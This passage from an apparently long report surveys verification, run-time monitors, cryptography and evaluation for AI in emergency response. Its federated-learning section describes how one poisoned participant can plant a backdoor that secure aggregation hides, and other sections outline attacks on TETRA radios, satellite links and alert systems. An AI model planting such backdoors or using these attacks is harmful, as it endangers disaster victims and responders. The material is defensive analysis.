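Farrell and colleagues list uncertain perception, assurance of the learned sensing and permission to operate as open problems. RoboStar's *Firefighting UAV*, the project's description of the drone's environment, assumes that there is no rain, the wind stays below 8 m/s and the drone is a point without size. It also assumes that the drone always detects a fire within half a meter and never detects one farther away. The real aircraft is more than a meter across, so its center could not come within half a meter of a wall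 without a collision. Any proof that relies on this description does not cover sensing problems such as smoke, missed fires and false alarms.

Engineers could instead give the detector a probability of missing a fire. If it missed 20% of fires on each pass and the passes were independent, all three passes would miss 0.8% of fires (0.2³). But smoke that hides a fire on the first pass will probably hide it on the next two. A model checker can calculate the result for any miss rate, but engineers have to measure that rate in tests on real fires.

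The strongest proof for this drone concerns a safety function that doesn't use the fire detector. In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues designed it for a separate onboard computer. Its inputs are a signal that the mission has started, a yes-or-no battery reading and a repeating radio pattern from the base. Its only output is whether the mission may continue. If not, the flight software must return the drone to base.

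The team proved two properties in a model that includes time. If the battery reading is low, the output is "no" in the same computing cycle and in every later one. If the radio pattern is missing for longer than a set limit, the output is "no" until the pattern returns. The design also treats loss of power as "no," so the drone returns home if the safety computer loses power. The intended hardware has two processors that run separately compiled versions of the program, and it switches off all outputs if its internal checks fail. Ribeiro and colleagues were still developing the automatic translation from the model to code for this hardware.

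The proof assumes that every input arrives in every cycle. The wider design assumes a clear route home and a base that does not move. The design also offers little protection against an attacker. The pattern in the verified version is just two alternating bits, so an attacker could copy it to hide a lost link. Jamming the link is even easier and would end the mission even if the safety function worked as designed.

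### Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

A run-time monitor checks a robot's actions as it operates and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. In a common arrangement, a complex controller handles normal operation, and a simple, proven one takes over when the monitor detects danger. The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to avoid the danger.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for another nuclear inspection robot. The monitor reads a laser scanner and sends a stop signal if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A second program then replaces every speed command from the navigation software with zero. In the laboratory, the robot stopped each time the team moved an obstacle into its path. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software.

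Benjumea and colleagues proved that the second program overrides the navigation software whenever it has received a stop signal. They also proved that if the monitor believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. But the monitor believes this as soon as it has sent the stop signal, so the proof would still hold if the brakes failed. The property also sets no deadline, as they acknowledge. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop (0.5² ÷ 2), so if it starts braking 5 cm from a wall, it will hit the wall even though the property holds.

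A better monitor would calculate the stopping distance from the current speed, allow for delay and sensor error, and confirm from the wheels that the robot had stopped. Even then, someone has to decide what the robot should do next. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this but can't by itself choose between braking earlier, driving only in safer conditions and stopping altogether. Benjumea and colleagues warn that a robot may stop somewhere dangerous.

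### A drone over a wildfire

Suppose a drone is mapping a wildfire when smoke blinds its cameras, it loses satellite positioning and its battery runs low. Each obvious fallback depends on something the drone may no longer have.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Position, battery and a clear route | The drone flies into terrain or another aircraft |
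| Hover | A way to hold position, and battery | Fire or wind reaches the drone, or it runs out of power and falls |
| Land at once | Clear ground below | The drone lands on a crew or in the fire |
| Climb above the smoke | Battery and empty airspace | The drone enters the path of a firefighting helicopter |

The proven safety function would correctly order this drone home, but the autopilot could not fly it there without position data. A mine-inspection drone in Farrell and colleagues' report returns without satellite positioning by retracing its own path. That might work over a fire too, but only if the drone's sensors can recognize the route through smoke.

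A fixed battery threshold is also risky. A drone that flies at 10 m/s can return from 3 km away in five minutes, but a 5 m/s headwind doubles the time to ten. If the threshold leaves enough power for six minutes, the drone will come down 1.2 km short of base, possibly in the fire. The monitor should therefore recalculate the energy needed for the return throughout the flight, using the current wind.

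The monitor also needs accurate sensor readings. GPS spoofing may produce a position fix that looks excellent but is wrong. Comparing the fix with motion sensor readings would reveal a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to catch. A pilot could take over only if the radio link still works and the pilot can see enough to choose a safe route.

Engineers can still prove some properties of the choice between fallbacks. If the monitor checks only whether position, battery and radio link are adequate, there are eight combinations. A model checker could confirm that the drone has a defined action for each one and never tries to return without adequate position data. It can't prove that the chosen action is safe, and for some combinations there may be no safe action. The best protection is for the drone to turn back when smoke first affects its sensors, while it can still navigate.

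### When the mission changes

Responders often change plans, and a proof may not cover the new plan. If they add a fifth stop to the nuclear robot's route, an engineer has to change both the model and the rule about the order of the stops. Rerunning the checks on such a small model should take seconds. Changing a setting can also require a new check. The fire-fighting drone's proof is for particular values of the radio pattern and time limit, because the checker needs a number for every constant.

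Yan and colleagues' method can update the evidence automatically when a robot's software model changes, but someone still has to rewrite any requirement that has changed. Test scenarios may be quicker to produce. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), language-model agents used short prompts to write 25 drone test scenarios, some of them for search and rescue. Two evaluators judged all of the scenarios relevant, though many were similar. An agency could use such a tool to simulate a new mission, but it would still need people to look for dangers the scenarios missed.

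Rerunning the checker doesn't help when a change invalidates an assumption. If the fire-fighting drone's base is a truck and the incident commander moves it, the safety function will still order a return to base, but the drone will fly to where the truck used to be. A heavier load of water doesn't affect the proof about commands, but it shortens the flight time that the battery threshold depends on.

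Leahy and colleagues suggest that future robots might recheck their own verification as conditions change, though engineers would then have to verify the rechecking software. For now, an agency could prove the rules for a range of permitted missions before the fire season and give crews a short list of conditions to confirm before each flight, such as maximum wind, maximum load and a fixed base. If the commander needs the truck to move, the crew should first land the drone or give it a landing point that does not depend on the truck.

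## Encryption and signatures for data, radio links, warnings and shared training

An attacker could copy the simple radio pattern that the fire-fighting drone uses to check that its link to the base is working. Cryptography is the usual protection against such forgery and tampering. It can protect everything an emergency AI system receives or sends, including sensor readings, radio traffic, public warnings and the updates agencies exchange when they train a model together.

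### Encryption, tags and signatures

Encryption uses a secret key to make a message unreadable to outsiders, but on its own it doesn't stop them from changing the message. Suppose a river gauge sends a water level of 6 meters as the binary number 0110. A stream cipher, a common type in radios, generates secret bits, here 1011, from the key and flips each message bit wherever the secret bit is 1. The gauge sends the result, 1101. An attacker who knows the format flips the second bit, so 1001 arrives. The receiver reverses the encryption with 1011 and gets 0010, or 2 meters, so the attacker has hidden the flood without learning the key.

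Authenticated encryption prevents this. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Designers also include a counter or the time, because an attacker could otherwise record yesterday's genuine "2 meters" and replay it today.

A message authentication code uses the same key at both ends, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. That is acceptable between a gauge and its data center, but not for a warning to ten million phones, because someone could extract the key by dismantling one phone. A digital signature uses two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. A certificate, signed by an authority that receivers already trust, identifies the public key's owner and gives an expiry date.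 An ordinary processor can check a common type of signature in under a millisecond, so speed is rarely a reason to leave signatures out. However, the signature takes 64 bytes, which is a lot on a narrow radio channel.

### One reading, from gauge to phone

The table follows a gauge reading of 4.6 meters until it contributes to a public flood warning.

| Stage | What cryptography can do | What can still go wrong |
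|---|---|---|
| The gauge measures the level | Nothing yet | Debris or tampering gives a false level |
| The gauge sends the reading | Reveal any change on the way and hide the contents | Someone jams the link |
| A data center merges readings | Confirm each source, then sign the merged data | A genuine source sends false data |
| The AI model makes a forecast | Show that nobody has swapped the model file | The forecast is wrong |
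| An officer approves a warning | Show which account approved it | The officer errs, or someone has stolen the account |
| Phones and stations receive it | Let them reject forgeries, if they check | The real system signs a false warning |

The sources' signatures on their observations don't cover the global grid that a weather service makes by merging those observations. The service therefore has to sign the grid too, and the forecasting computer has to check that signature. This would block the GenCast attack, which altered the finished grid, unless the attacker had broken into the computer that signs it.

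Secrecy matters much more for emergency calls, patients' details and the positions of police officers than for river levels, which many agencies publish anyway.

### A valid signature on false data

A signature shows that the holder of a key sent exactly these data, not that the data are true. Imgrund and colleagues list several ways to falsify satellite observations, including sabotage by an insider, tampering with transmissions, a break-in at a ground station and deliberate falsification by the operator. Of these, signatures reliably expose only tampering with transmissions. If the satellite signs its data on board, signatures also expose later changes on the ground, but not readings the operator falsified before signing.

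Arif and colleagues note that attackers could also get in through outside data providers with weaker security. A weather service that buys readings from a compromised provider would receive false data with the provider's valid signature. Likewise, if someone did heat the temperature sensor at the Paris airport, a signature on its readings would still have been valid.

Signatures and stronger authentication don't prevent authorized staff from sending false warnings by mistake. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert through the real warning system, and the correction took 38 minutes.

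Signatures are still useful after someone discovers false data, because they show which key signed it. The agency can then discard everything else signed with that key, and the key's owner can't easily deny responsibility. To discover false data, the agency needs independent evidence, such as a camera or a second gauge upstream. The second gauge should have a different key and preferably a different owner, so that one break-in can't falsify both.

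### Flaws in emergency radio

TETRA is a digital radio standard from 1995 that emergency services use in many countries. It carries mostly voice and some data, so it could supply an AI system with speech to transcribe and sensor readings to analyze. Its encryption algorithms were secret until Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted them from a radio. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels then published the first in-depth public analysis of TETRA's security in the 2023 paper *All cops are broadcasting*.

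The firm found five flaws. The best known is in TEA1, one of four encryption algorithms, where a hidden step shortens the 80-bit key to 32 bits. An attacker needs to try at most 4.3 billion keys instead of about 10²⁴, and the researchers did this on a laptop from 1998. They attribute the weakness to export controls, since TEA1 was meant for commercial users and European emergency services were supposed to have a stronger algorithm. But other flaws affected all four algorithms. Radios accepted a time signal that an attacker could fake, which could let a skilled attacker read or forge messages. The encryption also lacked an authentication tag, so it had the same weakness as the river gauge with the flipped bit.

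Manufacturers released software patches for some of these flaws. ETSI (2023), the European body that publishes the standard, also pointed to a new set of algorithms and recommended that TEA1 users add a layer of end-to-end encryption between the two radios in a call.

Midnight Blue next examined that additional layer. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists six new findings, all of which Midnight Blue confirmed in its laboratory or on real networks. One version of the end-to-end encryption shortened its key from 128 bits to 56, which cuts the time needed to try every key at a trillion guesses a second from about 10¹⁹ years to about 20 hours. Someone without any key could also insert speech into an encrypted call, and the receiving radios would play it as genuine. TETRA still lacked message authentication, so an attacker could insert false data as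 well. ETSI's fix for the fake time signal did not work.

In August 2025, The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reported that a patch was expected for only one of the six problems, an earlier fix that had failed. For the others, operators had to change settings, replace keys or buy a different end-to-end encryption product. An agency that sends sensor data over TETRA should therefore add its own authenticated encryption, which The Hacker News also lists as the remedy for false data.

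Patches reach radios slowly even after they become available. ETSI (2026) explains that national networks can have more than a million subscriptions, that the fire, police and ambulance services typically maintain their own radios, and that TETRA's data links are usually too slow to deliver software updates. If a technician needs ten minutes per radio, updating a million radios takes about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 years of full-time work for one person.

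Nobody has shown that criminals or foreign states used any of these flaws. Midnight Blue warns that most attacks using the 2023 flaws would be difficult or impossible to detect, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety.

### Satellite links without encryption

Remote gauges, cell towers and command posts often depend on satellites. For *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) aimed a consumer dish on a San Diego roof at 39 geostationary satellites and recorded traffic from 411 of their transponders (onboard relays). They estimate that anyone could set up a similar station for about $600.

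Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic, including mobile customers' calls and texts, Mexican police incident reports and a power company's repair orders. In nine hours, the team saw the phone numbers of 2,711 users of T-Mobile, whose remote cell towers used the satellites. Phones encrypt calls as far as the tower, but the tower's satellite link then broadcast them unencrypted to much of the continent.

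Some organizations had reasons not to use encryption. Equipment makers may charge extra for it, and it uses power and makes faults harder to find. One provider told the team that it could take up 20–30% of a link's capacity. Encryption adds proportionally more data to voice calls because their packets are so small. A common format sends 20 bytes of speech with 40 bytes of addressing, so another 20 to 30 bytes for encryption makes each packet a third to a half larger. Some emergency services had deliberately left their calls unencrypted to make them as reliable as possible.

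Other organizations believed they were encrypting their traffic, but a wrong setting or a software update had switched the encryption off. The network kept working, and the operators received no warning. An agency can't assume a link is secure because someone once configured it properly. It has to record its own traffic from time to time and try to read it.

The study was passive and covered only signals coming down from satellites visible from one city. It shows that eavesdropping is cheap, but not that an outsider could alter a sensor reading. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) later rescanned links used by T-Mobile, Walmart and the Alaskan telephone company KPU and confirmed that the companies had fixed them, according to the study's companion page, *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*. Several other companies reported that they had fixed the problem or were moving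 to encrypted links.

### Attacks on the warning itself

False radio data or satellite observations can mislead an AI model. An attacker can also bypass the model and attack the channel that carries its results to the public. None of the following cases involved AI, but the same channels would carry a warning based on an AI forecast.

US radio and television stations broadcast warnings through the Emergency Alert System. A station can receive an alert over the internet or by listening to another station, whose audio tones encode the type of emergency and the area. It then repeats the tones for other stations to pick up. *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes a series of attacks in which intruders took over poorly secured, remotely controlled station equipment and broadcast these tones along with a racist song.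 Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that one Houston station lost control of its signal during a live football game and restored its programming within the hour.

The FCC urged stations to secure their equipment in 2020, 2022 and 2025, but successful attacks continued into 2026. In June 2026 the FCC adopted what *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (Coats, 2026) calls the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Stations must replace default passwords with strong ones, install security updates promptly and restrict remote access. *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026) reports that later guidance narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers. These basic measures would probably have stopped most of the known attacks.

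The FCC has also proposed that stations authenticate every alert before transmitting it, which would stop one hijacked station from setting off others. It would not have protected the Houston station's own listeners, because the intruders replaced the sound on its way to the transmitter, after the point where the station would have checked an alert, and an ordinary radio cannot check a signature.

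Phones could check signatures on mobile alerts, but the design of the alert system hasn't required it. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Lee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder sent fake presidential alerts to phones using commercially available radio equipment and modified open-source software. They calculated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium with a 90% success rate. A lasting fix requires phone makers, mobile carriers and governments to agree on a signature format. In 2022, the FCC proposed requiring carriers to ensure that phones show only valid alerts. It closed that proposal in 2026, and the new security duties don't apply to carriers.

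According to SC Media's *Brazil’s emergency alert system investigated after ‘extreme’ fake alert sent* (2026), someone compromised the dispatch platform of Brazil's civil defense agency on June 20, 2026, and sent a false "extreme" alert to phones in several regions, including São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. Signing alerts would not have prevented this, because phones would have accepted a signature from the real platform. A second approval from a separate device would have helped more, although it takes time that an earthquake warning doesn't have. The attack also threatened the authorities' ability to send genuine warnings, because they had to secure and restore the platform.

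### Keys and certificates during a disaster

Several of these failures happened on backup equipment. The Houston station was using its backup after a power outage damaged the main transmitter site. Media Confidential (2025) reports that a Virginia station's backup audio source switched on automatically when it detected silence, and the signal it carried had been hijacked. KPU's unencrypted satellite link operated only when the main link was down. Agencies rely on backups when a disaster disables their main equipment, and staff rarely look at them at other times. Security tests should therefore include switching to the backup and checking that encryption and passwords still work.

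Certificates can cause genuine data to be rejected even when there is no attack. If a gauge's certificate expires during a flood, a strict receiver will discard all the gauge's later readings. A power cut can have the same effect by resetting a device's clock to a date before the certificate became valid. Zhang and colleagues cite the work of keeping certificates current as one reason satellite users avoid encryption altogether.

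An expired certificate is much weaker evidence of a problem than an invalid signature. If the signature still matches, the data haven't changed since someone signed them with that key. An agency could accept readings with expired certificates for a week and mark them for staff, while always rejecting those whose signatures don't match. It could also consider the consequences of acting on unverified reports. A report that the river is rising is reason enough to send someone to look, but the agency should never cancel an evacuation because of an unverified report that the river is falling.

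Without a connection, a field computer can't check whether the authority has withdrawn another device's certificate, for example after a theft. Crews can download the current list of withdrawn certificates before they leave, but their computers will still trust a device stolen after the download until they reconnect. Certificates that last only a few days shorten this period, but they are more likely to expire during a long emergency.

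Different agencies may also be unable to decrypt each other's messages. Critical Comms notes that end-to-end encryption products for TETRA are sometimes incompatible. When crews from two regions meet at a fire, they then have to talk without end-to-end encryption or pass messages through a dispatcher. Loading a common key into every radio before the season solves this problem, but a lost radio may expose the key. If each of 1,000 radios has a 0.1% chance of being lost during the season, the chance of losing at least one is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The Hacker News reports that an attacker who obtains a radio of one TETRA model can extract almost all of its keys, and that the manufacturer can't fix this. Losing one such radio would mean replacing the common key in the other 999, including those already at the fire. Separate keys for each region or each week would limit the damage.

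ETSI considers availability the most important security goal for many TETRA users. A radio that goes silent because of an encryption key problem may be more dangerous to a firefighter than one that outsiders can overhear. It therefore makes sense for voice radios to fall back to unencrypted speech if they clearly warn the user. Sensor data allow a better compromise, because an agency can send them unencrypted but still sign them so that any tampering can be detected.

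### Training a model together

Severe disasters are rare in any one place, so several agencies may want to train a model on their combined data. Privacy law may prevent them from pooling emergency calls or photographs of people's homes. In federated learning, each agency downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server averages these updates, and the process repeats.

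Farooq and colleagues (2023), in *FFM*, combined locally trained models from 18 stations to predict river floods five days ahead and reported 84% accuracy on past floods. That figure measures forecasting, not secrecy or resistance to attack, and it doesn't separate missed floods from false alarms.

Keeping training data local doesn't fully protect it, because model updates can reveal a lot about it. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the training images. Secure aggregation addresses this by ensuring that the server sees only the sum of the updates.

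Suppose three agencies' updates are 4, 7 and 1. (Real updates contain millions of numbers, each treated the same way.) Each pair of agencies secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one agency adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

| Agency | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 (with B), −2 (with C) | 7 |
| B | 7 | −5 (with A), +3 (with C) | 5 |
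| C | 1 | +2 (with A), −3 (with B) | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server sees 7, 5 and 0, which reveal nothing about the individual updates if the masks are random numbers from a large enough range. Their sum is still correct because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server receives only 7 and 5. These add up to 12, the same as the earlier correct total, but the true total for A and B is 11. The error of 1 occurs because the masks they shared with C, −2 and +3, no longer cancel out.

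Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a solution in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Before the round starts, each agency splits the secret used to generate its masks into pieces and gives them to the others. If C disappears, A and B contribute their pieces, and the server rebuilds C's masks and removes the error. But if C's message was only late, the server could remove the masks from the 0 when it arrived and read C's true update, 1. To prevent this, each agency also adds a private mask, which it splits into pieces in the same way. The others help recover either an agency's shared masks or its private one, never both.

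Recovery works only if enough agencies remain. If seven of ten agencies are needed to rebuild a secret and a regional blackout disconnects four, the server has to abandon the round. Losing a round is a nuisance before the season, but a serious problem if the agencies hoped to update the model during the disaster.

The method also gives small groups less protection. With C gone, A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 11 and learn that B's update was 7. Three agencies can use the method to hide their updates from the server, but they can't rely on it to hide them from each other.

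### Hidden updates can hide poison

If an attacker breaks into agency B and changes its update from 7 to 70, the change will stand out to a server that receives 4, 70 and 1 separately. The server can also use the median, which is 4, instead of the average, which is 25. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total of 75, which may look suspicious but doesn't show which agency is responsible. If the attacker sends 10 instead, the total is 15, which won't look suspicious.

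Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) that one malicious participant can, in a single round of training, plant a backdoor that works every time. In emergency management, such a backdoor might make a damage model label any building with a certain roof marking as intact. Secure aggregation makes the attack easier because it prevents the server from inspecting individual updates.

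One remedy is to have each agency prove that its update is within a limit. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, so B could show that its number is at most 10 without disclosing the number. The attacker could then no longer send 70, but could still send 10 in every round. These proofs also require extra computation.

The server could instead add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. With 30 agencies in ten groups of three, it can take the median of the ten totals, so one poisoned group has little influence. The agencies lose some privacy, because each total combines only three updates. Alternatively, each agency could split its update between two servers run by different organizations, which jointly check for outliers without either seeing the full update. The updates stay private only if the two organizations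 don't collude.

Agencies should test each new model on photographs the server's operator has kept out of training, and return to the previous version if the new one does worse. This test catches general damage but probably won't catch a backdoor, because the test photographs are unlikely to contain the attacker's pattern.

Any method that discards unusual updates may discard valuable information about a disaster. An agency that has just experienced an unprecedented flood may send a very unusual update, which may be the most valuable one of the year, but taking the median would discard it. Someone has to investigate an outlier before rejecting it, which is impossible if nobody can see where it came from.

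When a few public agencies train a shared model on aerial photographs of roofs, being able to inspect the updates is probably more important than hiding them. If the training data are recordings of medical emergency calls, hiding the updates may matter more, and the agencies then need one of the more demanding remedies.

### The cost of computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption also hides updates, by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers it cannot read. The agencies would send 4, 7 and 1 in encrypted form, the server would add them to get an encrypted 12, and only the holders of the decryption key could read the result. There are no masks to cancel, so if C dropped out, the server would get an encrypted 11.

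The disadvantage is that encryption makes the data much larger. Paillier encryption, a widely used scheme, turns a 32-bit number into a 4,096-bit one when used with a 2,048-bit key, so the data grow 128-fold. An update for an image model with 25 million weights would grow from 100 megabytes to 12.8 gigabytes, and sending it at 100 megabits a second would take 17 minutes instead of 8 seconds.

Measurements agree with this estimate. *BatchCrypt* (2020) found that encryption took most of the training time and increased the data sent about a hundredfold. Its system packs many numbers into each encrypted one. This made training 23 to 93 times faster than with ordinary homomorphic encryption and cut the data sent by a factor of 66 to 101, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Masks add much less data. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with about a thousand participants and a million values,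 their method sends 1.73 times as much data as no protection.

Homomorphic encryption also brings back the problem of who holds the keys. In *BatchCrypt*, all participants share one decryption key, so a single agency colluding with the server could read everyone's updates. Splitting the key among the agencies avoids this, but enough agencies must then be online to decrypt the result, as with the recovery of masks. The encryption also still hides poisoned updates. The packed version is feasible for agencies that have good connections and train between seasons, but masks are more practical for any training that must continue during a disaster.

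## Tests on past disasters and the shortage of rare events

Cryptography can show that a model received genuine data, but developers need tests to find out whether the model's answers are right. They usually test on past disasters because they already know the correct answers. They set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest and count its errors on the part it hasn't seen. The result depends heavily on which part they set aside.

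### Holding out whole disasters

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 satellite images from each of ten disasters, and a developer randomly picks a fifth of them for testing. The model will then have trained on hundreds of images from the same disaster as each test image, including some of the next street. If 90% of the hurricane images show damage but only 10% of the earthquake images do, a model could score 90% on both by recognizing the disaster and always giving the more common answer for it, which would not work in an eleventh disaster.

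To prevent this, researchers hold out whole disasters. With ten disasters, for example, they train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until each has been the test once. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) measures how much difference this makes. It uses two collections of before-and-after satellite images, xView2 (9,168 pairs from 19 disasters) and BRIGHT (3,029 pairs from 11 disasters, with radar "after" images). The task was to decide whether a scene contained any damaged building. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on damaged and undamaged scenes, so guessing scores 50%.

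| What the classifier received | Test set | xView2 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before and after | Random split | 80.7% | 81.8% |
| Images before and after | Unseen disaster | 63.8% | 56.8% |
| Image before only | Unseen disaster | 57.7% | 57.1% |
| Number of buildings only | Unseen disaster | 62.9% | 65.3% |

On unseen disasters, the classifiers lost more than half of their advantage over guessing on xView2 and almost four-fifths of it on BRIGHT. The last two rows are more worrying, because on BRIGHT an image taken before the disaster was as useful as the full before-and-after pair, even though it can't show damage. A simple count of buildings did even better, because a scene with many buildings is more likely to include a damaged one.

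These scores are averages over four large pretrained image models. Shibli and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. They also fed radar images to models set up for ordinary color pictures. A system built for the task would probably do better. Reworking the models' features with data from the training disasters raised the scores on unseen disasters only slightly, to 66.4% and 59.4%.

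The choice of test can also change which model looks best. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), the ChangeMamba network ranked first on the standard xView2 split but did poorly on disasters not in its training data, where a simpler two-step method performed best.

Flood maps have the same problem. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026), a study of flash floods in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, cites earlier findings that random splits inflate a common accuracy score by 5–15%, and holds out whole blocks of neighboring valleys instead. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026) held out each of 14 urban floods in turn. The predicted and true flood areas overlapped by 77.3% on average (the area in both maps divided by the area in either), but the overlap varied markedly between floods. Averages like this can hide events where a model does poorly. In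 *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (2026), simple water indices (formulas that combine a few color bands) beat every neural network on some events.

A disaster held out for testing can still influence a model. The surface-water study chose one training setting, the learning rate, for all events together, so it does not claim that its test events were completely unseen. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026), which predicts flood depth, held out 11 of 39 floods but kept those with the most data, including Hurricane Harvey's, in the training set. That is a sensible use of scarce data, but the test does not show how well the model would have predicted Harvey's flooding without training on it.

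The safest approach is to test on disasters that happened after developers collected the training data. The organizers of a 2026 competition, described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), tested on a California wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane from 2025 and kept the correct answers hidden. *GEOID-Flood* (2026) tested on floods from 2026 and trained the same network on five collections, and the results depended heavily on which collection was used. With one in which flooded areas were scarce, adjusting the whole network instead of only its last part reduced the overlap between predictions and correct answers from 51.2% to 38.0%.

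### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasters can test a model every day, but few days break records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, identified record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid cell passed that cell's most extreme value for the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. The values came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020.

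The team compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were generally more accurate across all weather in 2020, except that Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

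The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the models predicted too few records overall. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were held close to the most extreme values in the training data. HRES also tended to underestimate record heat and wind, though much less.

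In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the climate researcher Leonardo Olivetti points out that these AI models belong to an older generation that produces a single forecast. Developers train them to minimize the squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. A model that has learned that 36 °C and 42 °C are equally likely will therefore tend to forecast 39 °C. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it doesn't average extremes away.

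Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this mismatch explains much of the AI models' apparent weakness. They compared ensembles of forecasts instead of single ones. The AI ensembles were WeatherGen (an operational version of the GenCast model from the attack experiments) and Google's newer WeatherNext 2. The physics-based ensemble came from ECMWF and was tested both with and without a statistical correction learned from its past errors. All the ensembles forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

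| Forecasts of record heat | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the ensemble average | 2.8–4.1 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in predicting whether a record would occur, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |

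This time the physics-based ensemble underestimated extremes. Records occurred 48% more often than it predicted three days ahead, while the AI ensembles' probabilities were only a few percent too high. The statistical correction removed most of the difference in the first two rows, so a weather service can improve greatly on the raw physics-based ensemble's forecasts of record heat without adopting AI.

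The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The figures above use ECMWF's analysis of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, most of the AI ensembles' advantage disappeared, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles were again 7–19% better. But 50–52% of station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is probably partly because each forecast covers a grid cell about 28 km wide, which smooths out local heat.

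The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An agency shouldn't rely on the older single-forecast AI models to predict record-breaking weather of any kind. For record heat, the newer AI ensembles are at least competitive with physics-based models, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to struggle because they learn from the same past weather as the older models. The evidence for heat comes from one year, and neither study compared ensembles on record cold, wind or rain.

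### Tropical cyclones

AI models forecast a cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested them on 178 hurricane-strength storms worldwide. WeatherNext 2 predicted positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models underestimated peak winds, whereas the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models' underestimates may come partly from their training data, ERA5, which understates cyclone winds.

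A related Google model, WeatherNext Cyclones, narrows this gap. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it was trained on the records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather data. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were off by around 11 knots (20 km/h) on average.

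Official figures support much of this. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's model with the center's own forecasts for 2025. The model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better up to three days ahead. The two were about equal on Atlantic intensity, though the official forecasts were better at 12 hours and four days. In the eastern Pacific, specialized physics-based hurricane models predicted intensity better than Google's from 60 hours onward. The center's forecasters had begun using AI models that season, so the official forecasts weren't an independent comparison.

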